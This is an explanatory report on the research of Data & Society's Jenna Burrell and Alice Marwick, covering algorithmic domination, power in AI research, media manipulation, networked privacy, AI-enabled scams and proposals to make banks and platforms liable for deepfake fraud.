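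The sharpest disagreement in the collection is between the essays on open data and Indigenous data sovereignty. The introduction draws on Malavika Raghavan's essay on open data, meaning datasets that anyone can access, to show how activists use such data to hold governments to account. In the essay on Indigenous data sovereignty, Stephanie Russo Carroll, Marisa Duarte and Max Liboiron argue that openness always benefits settlers and their governments over Indigenous communities. Researchers and officials have often misread data about Indigenous people and used it against them, so the three want Indigenous nations to decide who collects, holds and sees it. The editors leave the conflict unresolved, which suits their purpose but won't help an official deciding whether to publish a dataset.

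Burrell and Singh admit that busy civil servants and experts in public administration did not take part as fully as they had hoped, which weakens the view from inside government. They also list surveillance and procurement among the words they left out, although surveillance was one of the three themes in 2022 and procurement was central to the original question. Several essays discuss them under other headings. Burcu Baykurt, for example, writes about "capture corporations", technology firms that become closely tied to the state they serve. But the essays do not explain how a city buys an algorithm or what it could demand in the contract.

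### From explanation to domination

In April 2024, Burrell published "Automated Decision-Making as Domination" in the journal *First Monday*. The paper is about who has the power to judge people by algorithm, whereas her 2016 paper on opacity was about why people can't see how an algorithm judged them.

She begins by arguing that researchers who study the ethics of machine learning too often treat fairness as a matter of distribution, meaning who gets loans, jobs or bail, and prefer definitions that a computer can calculate. She attributes this partly to how computer scientists learn from their elders which problems count as proper ones.

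Burrell takes her alternative from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that distribution is only part of justice. For Young, people suffer domination when institutions prevent them from helping to decide what they do or the conditions under which they do it. Burrell thinks domination explains the harms of algorithms, including those that computer scientists already acknowledge, better than unfair distribution does.

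A landlord's screening program shows the difference. Suppose its maker adjusts it until it rejects Black and white applicants at the same rate, and gives every rejected applicant an accurate list of reasons. The program now meets one common definition of fairness and is much less opaque. But the applicants still had no part in deciding that an old eviction filing should count against them, or that a program should screen them at all. If every large landlord in the city uses the same program, they can't avoid it by applying to another one.

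This change in the diagnosis leads Burrell to add to the remedies she recommended in 2016: legislation, assessments in which affected people take part, users' own efforts to resist or repurpose a system, and campaigns to ban some uses of it. An explanation of a system is still useful to someone who wants to campaign or sue, but it is no longer enough to determine whether the system is just.

Others have used the idea of domination to defend automation. The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram examine what they call "rule by automation", in which governments use automated systems so that officials need less discretion. An official with discretion can favor friends, punish people who annoy her or have a bad day, and those who depend on her have to keep her happy. A machine that applies a fixed rule to everyone frees them from that. On this view Burrell has it backwards, because the human decision-maker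 was the one who dominated. Sparks and Jayaram were not writing about Burrell, and they allow that human discretion may sometimes be important to freedom and equality.

Burrell's side can reply that automation moves discretion instead of removing it. Somebody still chooses the data, sets the threshold and decides when to change the model, and that person is further from the public than the official was. A claimant can argue with a caseworker, but she will probably never meet the contractor who set the threshold. This reply is good where a company sells a secret system to a government or a landlord, but weaker where a legislature has debated and published the rule and people can appeal the result, because then the public has had a say. How much an automated decision dominates people depends largely on who made the rule and who can change it.

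### Naming power in AI research

Burrell's paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024), a special issue of *First Monday* that she edited with Jacob Metcalf, who directed the AI on the Ground program. In their opening essay, *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"* (2024), Burrell and Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, influence over how people discuss the AI industry is itself a kind of power, and computer scientists may be unable to write about it in their own journals.

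The special issue grew out of rejections. Burrell told the journalist Justin Hendrix that after a conference turned down a paper of hers, she asked around and found colleagues with unpublished work on power in AI. Metcalf said in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that many earlier reviewers had, in effect, told authors not to name power or not to be so negative about the research community. The editors asked authors for the reviews they had already received, and the contributors then reviewed one another's papers.

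Two contributions look at the beliefs behind the industry. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the profit motive can't fully explain the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks. They trace the race to a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied the close-knit AI safety community and how its ideas reached the media and policymakers. Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

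The evidence about publishing is thin, because reviewers turn down papers for many reasons and a collection that starts from rejected work can't show how often critical papers get through. Computing conferences on fairness publish severe criticism of the industry, including work that draws on Young. Having contributors review each other was a way to support papers that had struggled elsewhere, but it also meant that few skeptics tested the argument. Making the case properly would require comparing reviews of critical and uncritical papers of similar quality. The broader point, that companies influence a field by paying for much of its research, doesn't depend on these rejections.

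Hendrix also raised the common complaint that critics like these dismiss the opportunities AI creates. Burrell called this a false choice and said people often use the word "optimism" to shut down discussion. Governments license and regulate cars without anyone calling them opponents of transport, and companies themselves drop technologies that won't make a profit. She declined to offer a rival utopia. She would rather see engineers build tools for particular problems, such as diagnosing disease, because people have a better chance of understanding and controlling a system that does only one job.

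The industry has since moved further toward general-purpose models, which now do much specialized work well. That makes her proposal harder to argue for, though it doesn't resolve her worry about control. Her paper on domination raises a different difficulty. The landlord's screening program is extremely narrow, but even if its makers understand it perfectly, the applicants still have no say in it. Narrowness can help engineers control a system, but the people it judges also need some power over the engineers and their customers.

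Metcalf returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy* (Metcalf and Young, 2025), an article about the influence of technology billionaires on the second Trump administration. It was part of a series that Tech Policy Press published with the institute. Burrell remains an affiliate and, according to Data & Society's *Jenna Burrell* page, is a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo.

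## Alice Marwick's directorship since 2024

Before becoming Data & Society's director of research, Alice Marwick was a fellow there in 2017 and led its Media Manipulation project, according to the organization's *Databites 100 Series*. She is a communication scholar who studies social media mostly through interviews, online observation and close reading.

### Media manipulation and its critics

*Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (Marwick and Lewis, 2017) examines how fringe groups on the internet got their ideas into mainstream news during the 2016 American presidential election. The groups included white nationalists, men's rights activists, conspiracy theorists and trolls, who post offensive material to provoke a reaction. They disagreed about a great deal but shared tactics that Marwick and Lewis call "attention hacking". They used memes and automated accounts, and approached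 journalists and influencers, to make their ideas more visible than the support for those ideas would justify.

A false story could start at a small outlet that couldn't afford to check it. If it drew enough readers, bigger outlets covered it, sometimes only to debunk it. Marwick and Lewis argue that even the debunking helped the manipulators, because people judge a subject's importance partly by how much coverage it gets.

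They put much of the blame on the news business. Local papers had lost advertising and staff, and editors everywhere were watching which articles got clicks. The public was also suspicious. In a September 2016 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans, and 14% of Republicans, trusted the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly.

The report brings together other people's research, journalism, the groups' own posts and case studies such as Pizzagate, the false story that a pedophile ring was operating out of a pizza restaurant. This is good evidence of how stories traveled, but it can't show how many votes they changed. Marwick and Lewis acknowledge this and cite three scholars who doubted that the far right's message boards had been critical to Donald Trump's victory. They also report that automated accounts made up 0.5% of the users posting on Twitter about the first presidential debate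 and produced 20% of the posts, but nobody knows how many people those posts persuaded.

In 2017, Marwick and Lewis thought it almost impossible to correct a false story once it was popular, because studies had found that contradicting people's beliefs strengthened them. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues and found no case of this "backfire effect". Debunking therefore looks more useful than it did then, although it still gives the story publicity.

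Critics of disinformation research as a field say that it exaggerates the power of false stories and encourages censorship. Labeling a claim disinformation gives platforms and governments a reason to remove it, though the claim may be merely unpopular, or even true. From 2023 on, Republicans in Congress accused researchers of helping federal officials get conservative posts taken down. In a related lawsuit, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek a preliminary injunction. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether officials had violated free speech.

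The usual reply is that describing how a story spreads is different from deciding who may tell it. Marwick and Lewis discuss proposals for platforms to flag false stories and for the public to learn media literacy, but they warn that these are largely untested and might backfire. Much of their diagnosis is about underfunded newsrooms, and newspapers can hire fact-checkers without any posts being deleted. The reply is a good defense of work like theirs, but a weaker one for researchers who report particular posts to platforms, since they influence what is removed.

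### Race, inequality and privacy

Marwick later led a project at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill called Critical Disinformation Studies, which, according to Data & Society (2024), set the agenda for bringing race and other structural inequalities into disinformation research. She and Rachel Kuo argued in 2021 that disinformation often reinforces existing hierarchies and has a long history, so researchers should not treat it as something that began with social media.

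The American stereotype of the "welfare queen" is a useful example. In the 1970s, politicians and newspapers spread the story, without the internet, of a woman, usually imagined as Black, who lived in luxury on public benefits. A scholar who follows Marwick and Kuo would ask who gained from the story and why so many people found it plausible, as well as how it spread.

This approach helps answer the censorship charge because it covers falsehoods from governments and respected newspapers, which makes it harder to accuse researchers of simply defending the official version. The 2017 report had already discussed the faulty articles about Iraqi weapons that *The New York Times* published before the Iraq War. But a scholar who starts from structural racism is making a political judgment, and people who reject that judgment will trust her findings less.

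Her other main idea is networked privacy, the subject of her book *The Private Is Political* (2023). Marwick argues that people's privacy depends on what friends, relatives and platforms reveal, as well as on their own choices. For example, a woman may keep her pregnancy off the internet, but her sister can reveal it by posting a photograph of the baby shower. Marwick says these losses of privacy do the most harm to people already marginalized because of their gender, race, sexuality or class.

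If she is right, consent forms and privacy settings can't do what lawmakers expect of them, because they rely on each person deciding alone. It is less clear what should replace them, because a law can limit what companies collect but can hardly stop the sister from taking a photograph.

### Her appointment and the 2025 strategy

Data & Society announced Marwick's appointment on September 11, 2024. Her stated duties were to improve the rigor and breadth of the research agenda, support research and seed new ideas, mentor the research team, and find new ways for the institute to work with its network and the public.

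The announcement gave no end date. Marwick's *About Me* dates her tenured post at North Carolina to 2020–2024 and lists a current research professorship there. So she does not seem to be a professor on temporary leave, as the institute had in mind when it described the job as rotating in 2021.

Data & Society published a new strategy for the whole institute in 2025, Marwick's first full year as director of research. The previous strategy had turned from big technology companies toward governments, communities and social movements. *Organizational Strategy* (2025) is more combative. It describes an unchecked technology industry with outsized influence over the state and commits the institute to shifting power from that industry to communities, movements and public institutions. The institute says it is not against technology or innovation.

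The strategy organizes research under three themes. One, "Democracy in the Age of AI", covers what AI does to information and to the institutions that produce it, such as journalism, universities and government. The planned work included policy briefs on myths about AI, support for state-level policymakers, and research on how AI affects science.

"Technology's Impacts on People and Climate" covers AI's energy use and the places burdened by it. One project studies AI-driven wildfire prediction in California and how it compares with residents' experiences. Another is an ethnography of rural Pennsylvania, where the technology industry is investing in AI infrastructure.

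"Worker Power and Collective Rights" includes work with unions on generative AI and with city governments on assessing the effects of AI. It also includes research on collective privacy, such as how changes in privacy affect workers' power. That is close to Marwick's idea of networked privacy, though the strategy has no named author and doesn't credit her with it.

Marwick heads the democracy theme. She also oversees the institute's four research programs: AI on the Ground, AI Civics, Labor Futures, and Trustworthy Infrastructures, which Amrute founded. The themes are meant to let the programs work together.

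In its strategy, Data & Society promises both rigorous evidence and evidence that supports "narratives that counter the tech industry's own." These promises can conflict, because a researcher can't know beforehand what the evidence will support. If a study found that an AI system helped the workers who used it, the institute would need to publish that result as prominently as a critical one, and part of Marwick's job is to make sure it does.

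### Scams and generative AI

Marwick's own research as director is mostly about fraud. In *ScamGPT*, Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025) reviewed what scholars and journalists knew about AI and scams. They define a scam as fraud that deceives the victim into willingly sending money or giving up personal information. Consumer scams cost an estimated $43.6 billion worldwide in 2023.

Scammers used to have to choose between sending the same clumsy email to millions of people and spending weeks studying one rich target. Generative AI makes the mass message more convincing and the personal approach much cheaper. Lana Swartz, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, told UVA Today's *Q&A* that methods that once required a team of researchers, and so made sense only against people like chief executives, are now affordable to use against ordinary people.

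The losses in the primer's cases vary widely. In one, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his bosses. In another, a woman's son lost $750 to criminals who had cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping. A fraud that elaborate would once have cost too much to carry out for $750. The woman told *The New Yorker* that the small sum was the most upsetting part.

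Translation software further extends criminals' reach by letting them write fluently in languages they don't speak. Some of the people who write these messages are victims themselves. The primer cites a *WIRED* investigation which found that Chinese-linked criminal groups had trafficked 200,000 people to Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and elsewhere over five years. Many work under guard and face violence if they fail to bring in money.

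It is much harder to say how much of the damage is due to AI. The loss figures cover all scams, not only those that used AI, and many victims are too ashamed to report what happened. Swartz and colleagues admit that there is very little research on who is most vulnerable to AI-enabled scams. They also include some scams that may not use AI at all, because they think these are likely to use it soon. The primer is therefore better evidence of what AI makes possible than of how much it has increased losses.

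According to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, adults under 60 are more likely than older people to report losing money to fraud, although older people report losing more overall. People tend to picture the victim as elderly and bad with computers, but one victim in the primer, Lilah Jones, worked in sales at Google. She received emailed instructions for the down payment on a house and called the title company to check them. Nobody called back that day, and she didn't want to delay the purchase, so she sent $130,000 to a criminal.

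Vulnerability in this account depends on people's circumstances more than on their intelligence. Gig workers find clients through platforms that may vet those clients badly. Immigrants deal with unfamiliar agencies, which criminals impersonate. People without bank accounts can't reverse a card payment. Swartz and colleagues also describe an economy in which young people who distrust institutions and worry about the future turn to sports betting, cryptocurrency and multi-level marketing. Someone who sees risky offers all day has more trouble recognizing a fraudulent one.

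This is why they want social remedies as well as technical ones. Software can flag a suspicious card payment, but it does little about money that a customer insists on sending by wire or in cryptocurrency. Some victims of romance scams keep paying after their friends and their bank have warned them. Fraud controls can also do harm if they lock out customers whose lives don't fit the patterns the software treats as regular.

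The social remedies include public education that doesn't shame victims. At Virginia Tech, researchers made interactive theater from interviews with scam targets, and audiences contributed their own stories. Swartz and colleagues like the idea but say there is very little evidence that any such program works. They also object to relying on education, because telling people to be careful shifts the blame from companies to victims.

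Swartz and colleagues compare scams with spam, which once threatened to make email unusable. Better filters, a federal law and more experienced users reduced it to a nuisance. The comparison is encouraging, but they accept that scams are the harder problem. A filter at one email company could catch most spam, whereas a scam may pass through an advertisement, a messaging app, a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange. They also concede that economic insecurity, which they regard as a root cause, won't go away soon. That leaves open what a government should do in the meantime.

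### Who should pay for deepfake fraud?

Marwick's next publication on the subject, *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026), addresses that question. Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University started the project with a team of students after Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, told her that Taiwan had made platforms liable for some deepfakes. Marwick says in *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud* (Hendrix, 2026) that the project was well under way when she joined it.

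In *Deepfake financial fraud*, Schiffrin and Marwick argue that governments should hold institutions accountable instead of relying on individual vigilance. According to a published summary, they compare about fifteen jurisdictions and favor laws that make intermediaries liable over laws that only require transparency. Their main examples are from Britain and Singapore.

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer within the country. The limit is £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. If a retiree in Leeds sends £10,000 to a fake investment adviser, her bank and the adviser's bank lose about £5,000 each. The adviser's bank now has a reason to be careful about who it lets open an account. A firm can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent, unless she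 was also vulnerable.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework assigns the loss according to who failed. Banks have duties such as sending real-time alerts, and telecom companies must block certain fraudulent texts. A bank that neglects its duties pays first. If only the telecom company failed, it pays, and if neither did, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, in which a criminal obtains someone's login details, but not payments that customers authorize themselves. A person who invested after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk would get nothing under it, whereas the British rule might cover her if she paid by domestic bank transfer.

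Governments, including these two, have also tried measures that don't move the loss at all, or do so only indirectly.

| Measure | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made media | European Union, China | Criminals can strip the labels or move to private messages |
| Registration of SIM cards | Kenya, Tanzania | It has not reliably reduced scams, and people buy cards through third parties |
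| Data-sharing among banks | Singapore, Taiwan | Banks can't detect every suspicious payment |
| Rights over one's own likeness | Some countries and American states | The criminals are hard to find and sue |
| A "duty of care" for platforms | Britain, European Union | Vague definitions of harm may lead platforms to remove lawful speech |

Schiffrin's case for targeting platforms comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose one advertiser in 500 is a fraud and costs users $10,000. The average loss is $20 per advertiser, so a $5 identity check on each would be well worth it. A platform would run the check if it had to cover the loss, but its users bear the loss instead, while the platform pays for the check and earns money from the fraudulent advertisement.

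The brief cites figures showing that Meta serves more than 15 billion "high risk" advertisements a day and earns about $7 billion a year from them. The company reportedly removes scam advertisements only when it is about 95% certain of fraud. Another reason to start with platforms and telecom companies, Marwick says, is that by the time a victim is at the bank, the criminal has already won her trust. She told Hendrix that reducing contact between criminals and victims by even 30% to 50% could save an enormous amount of money.

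The best examples for this argument support only part of it. The British rule makes payment firms pay for fraud losses, and Singapore's framework does the same for banks and telecom companies. Neither makes a social media platform pay when an advertisement on it started the fraud, although Schiffrin thinks platforms could prevent such fraud most cheaply. Experience in the two countries may show whether liability changes how banks behave, but it can't show directly what Meta would do.

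Platforms object that they have too many advertisers to check. Schiffrin finds this hard to believe because the platforms are taking those advertisers' money. Her argument is persuasive, since banks have had to identify their customers for years. The objections about privacy and speech are more serious. Identity checks make it harder to use a phone or a platform anonymously, which matters to dissidents as well as criminals. Marwick has mixed feelings about a general duty of care, because people can stretch the word "harm" to remove ideas they dislike. Critics say something similar about disinformation research. A narrow rule about verifying paid advertisers avoids most of the problem, because nobody has to judge opinions.

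Refunds may also make customers careless, which is why the British rule has an exception for gross negligence. A bigger worry, which follows from *ScamGPT*, is that banks that must pay for fraud have a reason to delay payments or close accounts whenever a customer looks risky. Those customers may be the immigrants and gig workers Marwick wants to protect, so liability would need to come with limits on how banks can turn people away.

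A rule that works in Singapore may not suit the United States, which Marwick says is much larger and has a very different political system. American law also protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose face appeared in many fraudulent investment advertisements, has had to sue Meta in California. Even within Europe, *The enforced technical mandate* finds the legal response to deepfake fraud fragmented, with the European Union emphasizing rights and Britain emphasizing safety.

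On March 6, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to pursue foreign criminal organizations that defraud Americans. Marwick pointed out that the order did not mention platforms, telecom companies or banks. She thinks pursuing the criminals won't be enough because they are too mobile. She also worries that AI agents will run scams around the clock, with fewer chances for a person to step in, as a pharmacy clerk she heard about did by telling a customer not to buy gift cards. She would be glad, though, if software replaced the trafficked workers who carry out scams.

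### Regulation beyond AI

On November 9, 2026, days after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, Marwick set out a broader program in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026). She argues that voters had given politicians a mandate to regulate technology, and that regulation should cover more than data centers and AI. Several winning candidates had campaigned against big technology companies, but she also lists the cost of living, tariffs and a war among voters' concerns, so the election result doesn't show how much they cared about technology.

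Marwick asked scholars and policy experts what they would put on a wish list, and many of the proposals are theirs. Her own priorities are to expand regulators' capacity, pass comprehensive privacy legislation and require companies to give researchers access to data. Because Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills, she expects many of the ideas to have a better chance in the states.

The easiest proposal is a rule like New York City's "Click to Cancel" law, which requires businesses to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. Robyn Caplan of Duke University told her that subscription traps, along with algorithms that set rents, are a visible sign of the industry's unregulated power. Caplan also wants platforms to disclose how much of their activity comes from bots. Advertisers, many of them small businesses, pay for clicks made by bots.

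The privacy proposals are more ambitious. The Privacy Act of 1974 governs what federal agencies may do with Americans' data, but in 2025 the tax and social security authorities began sharing immigrants' data with immigration enforcement. The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba would amend the act so that agencies couldn't share data freely or buy from companies what they may not collect themselves. She also wants an independent watchdog and a law limiting what companies collect. Limits on collection fit Marwick's theory of networked privacy better than consent does, because they protect people regardless of what their friends consent to.

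Marwick wants federal legislation to replace the confusing collection of state privacy laws. Twenty-four states now have comprehensive ones. Congress could pass a weak law that overrides stronger state laws, so whether her plan improves privacy would depend on whether states could still pass stronger protections.

Marwick's home page still listed her as Data & Society's director of research in November 2026. She was leading a study of young people's vulnerability to AI-enabled fraud, with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, and finishing a book about how Americans come to believe conspiracy theories and extremist ideas they encounter online.
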